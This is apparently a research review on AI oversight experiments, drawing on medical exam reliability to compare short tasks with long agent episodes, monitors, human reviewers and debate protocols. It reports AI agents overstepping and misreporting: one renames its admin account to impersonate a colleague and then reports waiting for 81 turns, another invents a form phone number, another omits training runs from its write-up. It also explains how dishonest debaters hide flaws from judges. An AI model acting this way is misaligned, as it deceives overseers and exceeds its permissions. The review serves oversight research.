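For more than a century, the main clinical exam for doctors used only one patient, much as METR's pilot study used only one program. When medical educators tested how well such exams worked, they found that a candidate's result with one patient poorly predicted the result with the next. They also compared long formats with short ones, which nobody appears to have done for oversight protocols.

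### The long case and the station examination

In the traditional long case, a candidate spends 30 to 60 minutes alone with a real patient, asking about the illness and doing a physical examination. The candidate then presents the findings to one or more examiners and answers their questions. Each candidate usually gets a different patient, and examiners mark without a fixed scheme, according to the review *The long case and its modifications* (Ponnamperuma, Karunathilake and colleagues, 2009).

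The main alternative, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), dates from the 1970s. Candidates move round a circuit of short stations, each with its own task, and actors often play the patients. The version for British psychiatrists has 16 stations and lasts 160 minutes (Michael, Rao and Goel, 2013, *The long case*). Some examinations also use short cases, in which a candidate sees a real patient for about 15 minutes.

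The candidate corresponds roughly to the judge in an oversight experiment, the examiner to the expert grader, and the case to the episode or short task.

### Case specificity

In the 1970s, researchers watched doctors and students work through problems while thinking aloud. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that success in diagnosing one case did not predict success in diagnosing another. *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) reports that later researchers found the same pattern in practically every kind of examination. *Clinical Reasoning* notes that performance has little consistency even between problems with the same diagnosis.

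This is called case specificity, and it surprised educators, who had thought of clinical skill as a stable trait like intelligence. It makes more sense if diagnosis depends mainly on what a doctor knows about the particular condition.

Examiners measure the damage with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between candidates. It runs from 0 to 1, and a test that decides whether someone may practise should usually reach 0.8. If one case has a reliability of r, then n similar cases together have a reliability of

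nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia*, analysed 592 "Hot Cases" from an examination for intensive-care specialists. In each case, the candidate spends ten minutes examining a patient in an intensive care unit and ten minutes with two examiners. The cases accounted for 63.4% of the variance in marks, the candidates' ability for 25%, the examiners' strictness for 3.5%, and other errors for 8.2%. The 63.4% includes both how hard a case was for everybody and how well it suited a particular candidate, because the college had not recorded the cases consistently enough to separate the two.

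Each candidate takes two Hot Cases, and marks on the two correlated at only 0.30. The two cases together had a reliability of 0.42, and a candidate would need 11 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8.

### More cases or more examiners

Hoffman and colleagues also projected the reliability of other arrangements. Four markings would give a reliability of 0.42 if two examiners marked each of two cases, but 0.57 if one examiner marked each of four cases. With two cases, even an unlimited number of examiners would raise reliability only to about 0.44.

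*A literature review of the long case and its variants* (Thornton, 2012) reports the same pattern in an examination in Bahrain. The projected coefficient was 0.61 with 10 examiners and 0.62 with 50, but 0.84 with four cases and two examiners per case.

These results suggest that the team with 200 expert hours should have one expert grade each of 25 long episodes rather than two experts grade each of 12. But a second grader may be worth more in oversight than in these examinations. The Hot Case examiners discussed each candidate before settling their marks, which probably inflated the 0.91 correlation between them, and the professionals in GDPval agreed much less closely. Random grading errors also make the protocol effect look smaller, and adding episodes doesn't correct that. A team could have two experts grade the same few episodes to estimate how large these errors are.

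Stricter marking schemes improved reliability less than examiners had hoped. In one trial that Ponnamperuma and colleagues describe, a structured grid of questions did not significantly change how often two examiners disagreed. Van der Vleuten and colleagues report that examiners in station examinations agreed slightly less on overall ratings than on checklists, but that the overall ratings were more consistent from station to station and better at separating experts from novices. If the same holds for agents' work, experts who score ten separate claims in a run should also record an overall verdict.

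### Long and short cases, hour for hour

Case specificity seems to favour short cases, since examiners can fit more of them into a day, but each one tells examiners less about the candidate. According to Ponnamperuma and colleagues, Wilkinson, Campbell and Judd (2008) estimated in *Reliability of the long case* that a candidate in an Australian examination for physicians would need at least five or six long cases of 85 minutes each to reach a reliability of 0.8. For the physicians' examination, Hoffman and colleagues give a reliability of 0.38 for one long case and 0.71 for two long cases plus four short ones. By the formula above, two long cases alone would reach only 0.55, so the short cases contributed a good deal.

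Two years later, *The reliability of long and short cases undertaken as practice* (Wilkinson, D'Orsogna and colleagues, 2010) reported that a single case under examination conditions had a reliability of 0.36 if long and 0.21 if short. Two short cases would reach 0.35, almost as much as one long case, and would take examiners about 30 minutes, compared with 25 for the long case. In workplace practice cases, where examiners had less training and the format was looser, reliability fell to 0.22 for long cases but only to 0.18 for short ones. Long agent runs might similarly need better-prepared graders than short tasks do, although the study covered only 59 candidates.

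*Standardized or real patients to test clinical competence?* (Wass, Jones and van der Vleuten, 2001) compared long cases with stations in a final-year examination of 214 students. Examiners watched students question two real patients for 14 minutes each, then heard a seven-minute presentation. Two pairs of examiners rated both cases for 79 of the students. From these marks, Wass and colleagues projected that ten such cases would have a reliability of 0.84 with single marking and 0.88 with double marking. The projection for the station examination was 0.73. They concluded cautiously that long cases were no more and no less reliable than stations.

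The long cases in this study each took 21 minutes, a quarter of the time of the Australian long case, and tested only history-taking (questioning the patient). The study is therefore better evidence on how real patients compare with standardised stations than on the effect of task length.

The table sets several formats side by side, with projected figures for all but the Bahrain examination and the surgeons' stations.

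| Format | Cases | Time per case | Candidate's total time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stations for trainee surgeons | 38 | 4.5 minutes | 3 hours | Above 0.8 |
| Hot Cases, two examiners | 11 | 20 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes | 0.80 |
| Observed history-taking, one examiner | 10 | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 0.84 |
| Observed cases in Bahrain, two examiners | 4 | 45 minutes | 3 hours | 0.84 |
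| Traditional long cases, two examiners | 5 or 6 | 85 minutes | 7 to 8.5 hours | 0.8 |

The surgeons' figures come from *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, which also reports that most station examinations have a reliability of only 0.5 to 0.6. Where examiners watched the whole case, three to four hours of testing were enough to reach about 0.8, whether each case took five minutes or 45. Traditional long cases took candidates twice as long, but examiners attend for only 25 of the 85 minutes in each case. Five or six cases would therefore take examiners two to two and a half hours, plus any time they spend seeing the patients beforehand.

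Small differences between these rows mean little because the studies tested different groups of people. Reliability is higher in a group of very mixed ability than in a group of similar ability, even when the cases are identical.

van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, collected similar figures for equal testing time. The long case had a reliability of 0.60 after one hour and 0.86 after four, against 0.54 and 0.82 for stations. They warn against picking a winner, because each format's figures come from a single study. The long-case figures also look like those of Wass and colleagues in another form, since 0.84 over three and a half hours works out at 0.60 for one hour. They probably add no independent support.

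Elaborate written simulations of a patient were less reliable in the same collection, at 0.36 after an hour of testing, and short written cases about a few key decisions were no better, at 0.32. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that any format can be reliable if the exam includes enough cases, examiners and patients.

### The dispute over the long case

None of this shows whether an examination tests the right thing. In the *BMJ* in 2002, Norcini asked whether the long case was dead. According to Ponnamperuma and colleagues, he acknowledged that it requires a candidate to gather information, interpret it and plan treatment, as real practice does. But he thought 30 years of evidence had shown that its results were not reasonably reproducible. He also objected that candidates spend most of the time unobserved.

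Norman, writing in the same journal that year, thought that several observed long cases might be slightly more reliable than stations, and warned that intuitions about examinations often conflict with the evidence. His view is compatible with Norcini's, whose criticism applies most strongly to a single unobserved case and whose remedies included more cases and direct observation.

Other defenders of the long case cared more about authenticity. Teoh and Bowden, whom Thornton quotes, asked whether anyone would judge a music student on scales and short pieces but never on a complete work. Michael and colleagues argue that ten-minute stations cannot reproduce the hour-long assessments psychiatrists do every day. They worry that competent trainees may fail while less able ones pass by preparing for the format.

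Thornton points out, however, that doctors in many jobs rarely spend an hour with a new patient. A trainee in general practice may have ten minutes, and most clinic appointments are follow-ups. Whether the long or the short format is more realistic depends on the work. In oversight, too, a supervisor who approves hundreds of small code changes a day does something closer to a series of short tasks than to one long episode.

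The two sides also disagreed about how examinations affect learning. When van der Vleuten and colleagues' medical school introduced stations, students began memorising the checklists. Michael and colleagues reported an anecdotal impression that psychiatry trainees had become unwilling or unable to assess whole cases. In interviews for *Perceived educational impact of the medical student long case*, students said the long case motivated them to spend time with patients, but a few had neglected shorter encounters that would not prepare them for it. In oversight research, protocol designers would be the ones adapting to the test, and they might tune a critic to 50-line programs rather than to a week's work.

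As a compromise for psychiatry, Michael and colleagues proposed replacing the 16 short stations with six to eight stations of 20 to 30 minutes. *Long case: the case against its revival*, a reply to them, objects that both formats show what a doctor can do in an examination, not what the doctor does at work. Hoffman and colleagues similarly acknowledge that studies in their own field usually evaluate the examination because actual competence is so hard to measure. A reliability of 0.84 means that another set of similar cases would rank the candidates in much the same order, but it is not evidence that the top-ranked doctors give better care.

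### What carries over to oversight experiments

The reliability coefficients from these examinations do not apply to oversight experiments, because an examination has to rank individual people, while an oversight experiment estimates an average difference between protocols. Hot Case marks are a poor basis for ranking candidates, but their average is precise. With 296 attempts at two cases each, the standard error of the mean mark is about 0.07 on a ten-point scale, if we treat the attempts as independent. If all the candidates were equally good, the reliability would be zero however many cases they took, but the average would still be precise.

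The important quantity for comparing protocols is how much the protocol effect varies from one episode to the next. Using the same episodes for both protocols cancels most differences in difficulty, but it doesn't remove the variation that arises when a critic is useful on one episode and misleading on another. Hoffman and colleagues' 63.4% includes both kinds of variation, so a team can't use it, or the figure of 11 cases, in the formula for the standard error of a protocol effect. Ponnamperuma and colleagues report that, in the 2008 Australian study, uneven performance alone explained about as much of the variance as the candidates' ability did.

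The need to sample many cases does apply to AI oversight research, because it matters for estimating averages as well as for ranking. Twenty-five episodes from one software project may be little better than a handful from different kinds of work. Doctors perform inconsistently even on two patients with the same diagnosis, so two agent runs that look similar may not be interchangeable either.

Short tasks are also not necessarily more reliable than long episodes for the same expert time. In the 2010 study, long and short cases were roughly equally reliable for the same examiner time, contrary to what the simple argument from sampling would predict. But examiners spent only 25 minutes with the candidate on a long case, compared with about 15 on a short case. In the example with 200 expert hours, a long episode takes 24 times as much expert time as a short task. Twenty-four short cases like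 those in the 2010 study would have a combined reliability of 0.86, compared with 0.36 for one long case. At that ratio, short cases would be much more reliable for the same expert time, and long episodes would need some other justification, such as a large length gap.

Experts could narrow the ratio if, like long-case examiners, they heard a summary of the run and asked questions instead of reading the whole record. But they might miss things that a summary leaves out. In a 2001 experiment by Wass and Jolly, described by Ponnamperuma and colleagues, one pair of examiners watched the candidate with the patient and another pair heard only the presentation. Watching revealed a distinct part of clinical competence that the presentation did not. Similarly, an expert who relied on an agent's summary would probably have missed the repeated training runs that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its write-up.

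## What is lost when a long episode is cut into short tasks

Cutting a long episode into short tasks can affect both the judge and the agent. The judge may need information from elsewhere in the run, and an agent that does the pieces separately may make different mistakes than it would in one long run. Researchers have measured the effect on agents much more directly than the effect on judges.

### Three reasons why agents fail more often on long tasks

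Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, but this alone doesn't show that length makes their work worse. Peng and colleagues distinguish three possible causes: compounding errors, harder stages and dependence on earlier history.

The risk of failure compounds even if the quality of the work stays the same. Suppose an agent has to make four unrelated repairs to a program and gets each one right 80% of the time. It will get all four right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

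Long tasks may also contain harder stages. A large migration project might include a fault that no test reveals, and an agent would struggle with that fault even as a separate task.

History matters when earlier work makes later work harder, as when an agent builds on its own mistake or loses track of the goal in a long record. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple artificial task and varied only the share of errors in the history, keeping its format and the point of testing the same. Models were more accurate when the history contained fewer errors.

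Researchers can calculate compounding from short tasks, and they can include hard stages if they know which ones to choose. But if the agent starts every stage from a clean state, short tasks can't show how its earlier work affects its later work.

Ordinary long runs don't separate the causes either. In a test that Peng and colleagues mention, the agent condensed its history partway through in 71 runs, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have caused the failures, or the runs that needed it may already have been going badly. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on tasks that they lengthened step by step, and found that planning and memory errors became dominant as length increased. An AI model labeled the errors after reading the runs, so the labels describe how the agents failed but don't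 establish why.

### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a measure of what a long run adds to separately tested stages. Researchers divide the task into stages that can be checked and run the agent on each from a prepared starting point, with the earlier stages already complete. If q₁ to qₙ are its success rates on the n stages, the expected success rate for the whole task is

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

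The researchers then let the same agent do the whole task in one run, many times over, and record how often it succeeds. The horizon residual is

ln(P(expected) / P(observed)).

In the example with four repairs, the expected rate is 41%. If the agent completes all four in 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. This means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its results on the separate repairs. Hard stages don't raise the residual, because the expected rate already includes their low success rates.

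A residual near zero means the full runs went about as well as predicted. A negative residual means they went better than predicted, which can happen when a long run lets the agent recover from mistakes. Suppose a final test shows the agent which repairs failed, and it fixes half of them on a second attempt. Its success rate per repair rises from 80% to 90%, so it completes all four repairs 66% of the time instead of the predicted 41%, and the residual is ln(0.41/0.66), or about −0.47. Recovery can also hide the effect of inherited mistakes. If they lower the success rate as much as second attempts raise it, the residual is zero even if both effects are large.

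Researchers who can check each stage of the full runs can also see where the shortfall appears. Let rᵢ be the agent's success rate at stage i of a full run, given that it completed the earlier stages. The residual is then the sum of ln(qᵢ/rᵢ) over the stages. If the four repairs contributed 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the third would be the place to look first, although something the agent did earlier might be the cause.

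The measure needs many full runs. With m independent attempts at each stage and m full runs, its variance is approximately the sum of (1 − q)/(mq) over the stages, plus (1 − P)/(mP), where P is the observed success rate of the full runs. With m = 50, the stages in the example contribute 0.02 and the full runs 0.18. The standard error is about 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. Automatic tests can easily grade 50 repair runs, but 50 open-ended episodes at eight expert hours each would take 400 hours.

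The result also depends on how researchers prepare the starting points. An instruction to repair the date parser reveals where the fault is, but in a full run the agent might have to find it. Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable sets of starting points could give residuals of opposite sign. They recommend drawing a conclusion only if the sign is the same for every set chosen in advance. They found no published study that had carried out their whole procedure.

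### Bugs repaired one after another

The closest comparison is *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), which groups 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code and appear in the order the project's developers fixed them. Seven AI models attempted each bug separately, starting from code that contained the developers' repairs for all the earlier bugs. The models also worked through each chain in order, with their own repairs left in place.

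On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct state and 36.5% when they started from their own. The table averages the published results for the seven models on the 97 chains of exactly three bugs.

| Percentage of bugs fixed | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct starting state | 55.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| The agent's own earlier repairs | 55.8 | 34.9 | 21.9 |
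| The same, with the earlier conversation kept | 55.4 | 35.3 | 23.2 |

The later bugs were no harder than the earlier ones, so difficulty can't explain the fall. Keeping the conversation from earlier bugs barely helped, presumably because the damage was in the code. In the simplest of three agent set-ups, models failed on second and third bugs 663 times, and in 318 of those cases the same model had fixed the bug when it started from a correct state.

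The agent had sometimes changed too much, but more often too little. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file, missing changes outnumbered excessive ones by about nine to one. In one chain, the developers' repair covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. It later made the right change for the next bug, but a test still failed because the other three files were out of date.

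Cutting a run into short tasks makes it easy to overlook a necessary change that was never made. The first repair does what the bug report asks, and the second edit is correct, so a judge who saw only one of them might reasonably approve it.

The share of chains in which every repair succeeded was 20.0% when the models started each bug from a correct state and 17.0% when they worked through the chain, a surprisingly small difference. The rough horizon residual is only ln(20.0/17.0), or 0.16. An agent that succeeds throughout a chain inherits only working repairs, so most of the drop in the table must come from bugs that followed a failed repair. The models fixed the third bug in about 22% of chains and the whole chain in 17%, so only about 5% of chains had a successful third repair after an earlier failure. The tests partly explain this low rate, since a later bug's tests may use code that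 the earlier repair should have supplied.

Testing the bugs separately would therefore lose little if a team only wants to know how often an agent completes a whole chain. But it would remove nearly half the later failures, which is a large loss if the team wants judges to see realistic mistakes. *EvoArena* (2026) deliberately removes such failures by replacing the agent's work with the correct version after each step in chains of 5 to 15, because it tests how well agents adapt to changing software. To keep inherited mistakes in an oversight experiment, researchers would have to cut their short tasks from the record of a complete run.

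Jin and colleagues' results may not hold for other kinds of work. They kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from a correct state, which excludes chains dominated by very hard bugs. No chain has more than five bugs, and the agents had at most 30 minutes for each, so these runs are much shorter than episodes that would take an expert a day to grade.

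### Why the milestone results are not yet a residual

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a larger drop on longer work. They divided the histories of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes with a common purpose. Agents scored more than 80% when they attempted each milestone from a correct version of the project. When they had to keep developing their own version, the best score, from Claude Opus 4.6, was 38.03%. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work.

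The 80% and 38% are scores that give partial credit, not probabilities of success, so it would be a mistake to put them into the formula for the residual. The score combines recall, the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks things that used to work. If a milestone requires ten new tests to pass and the agent gets eight to pass without breaking anything, recall is 0.8, precision is 1 and the score is 2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or 0.89, even though the milestone is incomplete.

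The continuous score is also an average over milestones, while calculating the residual requires the share of runs that complete the whole project. The projects have 14 milestones on average, and 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. Comparing that 4% with the continuous score of 38% would suggest that agents did far better than expected in continuous work, when they actually did worse. A proper calculation would combine the completion rates of individual milestones according to the dependencies between them. Even then, the highest completion rate in continuous work was 13.37% of milestones, so hardly any run would complete a whole project, and the residual would be too unstable to interpret.

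Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but precision levelled off as they broke existing features and left them broken. A short task would miss this damage if it tested only the latest feature. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so current agents may well lose less.

### Causes and symptoms in different pieces

Judges' ordinary errors also compound. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces and rejects an episode when any piece fails, the judge will reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of sound ten-piece episodes. As with the four repairs, researchers can calculate this from short tasks, but not how often judges miss problems whose evidence lies outside the piece they are checking.

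In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some software. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A judge who saw only part of the waiting period would see an agent patiently waiting for a colleague.

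The same paper traces the origins of failure in 95 runs by teams of AI agents. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. If such a run were cut into 24 equal pieces, the fault and the visible failure would be about 16 pieces apart. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

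The study counts the final wrong output, or the end of the run, as the symptom, which accounts for part of the distance. Many of the runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger group. Claude identified the faults, and the researchers checked its choices against human labels for a slightly different question. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but any judge who sees one piece at a time could plausibly have this problem.

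### Decisions that look reasonable

Some decisions are wrong only because they conflict with a requirement stated elsewhere. They may look normal where they appear, as did the phone number that an agent invented for an app store form. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI monitors notice such decisions in software work. It has three parts with 100 cases each.

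In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description and left the software unchanged. The monitor has to identify behaviour that the shortened description no longer covers, such as how the software scores unanswered questions. In SilentSwap, they kept the description and made five changes to the software that contradict the description but pass all the existing tests. One program is supposed to accept only exact matches with the right answer, but now accepts answers with a similar meaning. Either rule could be sensible, so the monitor has to compare the code with the description. FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between programmers and agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. In one, the agent's clean-up would have deleted data that the user wanted to keep.

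Eight AI models acted as monitors, working either from the original material or with a map that groups related evidence and links it to its source. The table shows how well they understood the problem, as scored from 0 to 1 by two other AI models.

| | Average, original material | Average, with the map | Best monitor, with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identifying missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
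| SilentSwap: explaining what changed | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: identifying the decision to check | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Monitors did worse on longer inputs. Sun and colleagues divided the cases into thirds by length and averaged the results of three monitors. In FeedbackTrace, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest cases but only 42% of the longest. The map raised the figure for the longest cases by 11 percentage points, still well below that for the shortest. However, the study compared different cases rather than longer and shorter versions of the same case, so the longest ones may also contain subtler decisions, and that added difficulty may explain the worse results.

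Cutting these cases into short tasks could make them harder or easier to judge. If a task showed the deletion without the user's earlier instruction, the judge would have no reason to object. If it showed both, the judge would probably notice the conflict at once, but only because someone had already found the two relevant passages.

### People reviewing agents' records

The monitors in AgentMonBench were AI models. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people in three experiments with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent and could see its list of actions and screenshots.

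In one task of the first experiment, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's most common fault was to estimate the price for a child when it couldn't find one. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. They found the full record long and repetitive.

The second experiment tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants did different tasks with each format, so the differences may not be due to the format. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this because it showed the process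 most prominently.

In the third experiment, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new interface with the ordinary one. Participants gave the right verdict on 37 of 48 answers with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. With the new interface, they found errors faster (230 seconds on average instead of 271), but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 on average instead of 3.6, on a seven-point scale). With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a substantial change in accuracy, and the rise in confidence is also uncertain.

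These reviews took about four minutes each, so they are not evidence about day-long episodes, but they suggest that summaries won't easily solve the problem of length. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a list of actions detailed enough to reveal errors overwhelms the reader, while a summary can hide those errors. A longer run would presumably make both problems worse.

Some mistakes, however, are easier to find in a short task because the judge has nothing else to look at. In the aquarium example, a judge who had to check only where the child's price came from would probably have seen that the agent had estimated it.

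### Silent defects in short tasks

People also miss mistakes when they have very little to read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in two, and had a defect that the check missed in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

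Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In the other 43, they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
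| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in other ways, such as reading the code directly. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking but never tried an input that would expose it. Five did produce evidence of the defect but failed to see what it meant.

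These failures don't depend on length. If judges overlook a fault in a long agent run, they might have overlooked it in a ten-minute task too, so researchers need to compare the run with a short version before they blame the length of the record. Testing protocols that help people choose revealing checks also takes little expert time when the tasks are short.

Performance on one short task is still a poor guide to performance on another. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. They fixed 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects themselves, and participants may have behaved differently from programmers responsible for real software.

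### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In all these examples, a judge could recognise the mistake if someone pointed to it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case. In tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

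Debate is supposed to reduce a large problem to one small check. In the form that relies most on this idea, one debater divides a claim into parts, the opponent picks the part most likely to be wrong, and they repeat this until the part is small enough for the judge to check. This works only if the opponent can tell which part is wrong.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all necessary, and each looks 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument probably contains an error even though no single step looks wrong. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error. The judge can't accept the objection that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

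Cutting such an argument into short tasks would hide the error almost completely. If an expert graded ten of the 100 steps at random, the faulty one would be among them only 10% of the time, and even then the expert might well approve it. The debater doesn't need to know where the error is, so an agent could produce such an argument without intending to deceive, for example in a long research report with many plausible assumptions.

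*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way around this. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each, without finding the error. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each step 99%. Together these estimates make the conclusion unlikely, and a dishonest prover who doesn't know where the error is has no good way to show that any one estimate is too low.

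For correct answers to win under the protocol, the prover's argument must also be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to the conclusion. A sound argument with 100 necessary steps is not stable. If every step is certain but the estimator gives each one 99%, the conclusion's probability falls from 100% to 37%, and the prover can object only to an error of one percentage point in each step. The same errors would lower the conclusion's probability much less if several independent lines of evidence supported it.

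According to the paper, the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover's incorrect argument, but judges may reject good work that rests on a long chain of reasoning. The guarantee is mathematical and does not come from an experiment with human judges. To measure how often the protocol rejects sound work in practice, researchers would need episodes in which a correct conclusion depends on many steps, and they couldn't get these by grading the steps one at a time.

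## Whether findings from short tasks have held up in other settings

Cutting up a long episode can hide mistakes from a judge, so a protocol that works on short tasks may fail on long episodes. Running the same protocols on short and long versions of the same tasks would test this directly, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Peng and colleagues propose a matched comparison of this kind for agents' own work, and the experiment with chains of bugs came close to one, but neither involves judges. The nearest evidence comes from studies that changed something other than length, or changed length without comparing protocols.

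| Evidence | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Debates about stories | Debaters, judges, the judge's access to the story | Length of the stories |
| Debates on other subjects | Subject, judges, baseline | Short questions |
| Summaries of books | Length, from short passages to whole books | Kind of task, with no second protocol to compare |
| Software changes | Scoring, by automatic tests or human review | The changes themselves |
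| Research engineering | Time allowed | The tasks |

### Debates about the same stories

Four experiments between 2022 and 2024 tested debate on QuALITY, the collection of questions about long texts that Bowman and colleagues also used. Most of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The experiments reached different results, and the length of the stories can't be the reason.

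In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question about a story and to pick short quotations in support. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story. With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Quotations raised this to 72% to 74%, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement, with judges right 68% to 72% of the time.

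One possible explanation was that the two arguments never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding counter-arguments. They also kept only the better half of their 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them, but the difference was not reliable.

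Two later experiments hid the story from the judge, who saw only the parts the debaters quoted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Its baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

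| Study | Debaters | Session | Judges | Right with debate | Right without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Human writers | 90 seconds, story visible | 194 online workers | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Human writers | Up to 5 minutes per judgement, story visible | 16 selected from 32 | 72% | 75% with quotations only |
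| Michael and colleagues | People | About 1,000 words, ended by the judge | 19 people who also debated | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | As above | As above | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Three rounds, at most 900 words | 21 trained people | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% unaided |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | As above | AI models | 76% | 54% with consultancy, 48% unaided |

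The measured effect of debate therefore ranged from slightly negative to 28 percentage points, even though the stories were about the same length. A team that compared one of these experiments with a later one on long agent runs could easily mistake the effect of a different set-up for an effect of length.

The judge's access to the story probably explains much of the range. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking. The quotations in the 2022 experiments fit this explanation. In the main comparisons of the two later experiments, judges never saw the quotations without the arguments, so these comparisons can't separate the two benefits.

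The judge of a long agent run has the whole record, but nobody has time to read a thousand pages, so in practice the judge may depend on what the debaters point out. The experiments with a hidden story are therefore the closer analogy. However, Khan and colleagues had software that checked whether each quotation came from the story, and they warn that without it a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Software could check quotations from an agent's record in the same way, but it would be less useful when the fault is something the agent failed to do, because there is no passage to quote.

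The amount of evidence matters too. In the debates between people, the judges saw only about 175 words of a 5,000-word story, or 3.5%. The same share of a thousand-page record would be 35 pages, so either the judge would have to read much more or the debaters would have to be much more selective.

The skill of the debaters may also matter. In the 2023 experiment, replacing people with GPT-4 lowered accuracy with debate and raised it with consultancy. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, but only 60% of the time when a human did. Khan and colleagues later used a second model to pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts from AI debaters, and accuracy with debate was 10 points higher than with consultancy. Someone who tested only the unimproved GPT-4 debaters would have concluded that debate between AIs doesn't help.

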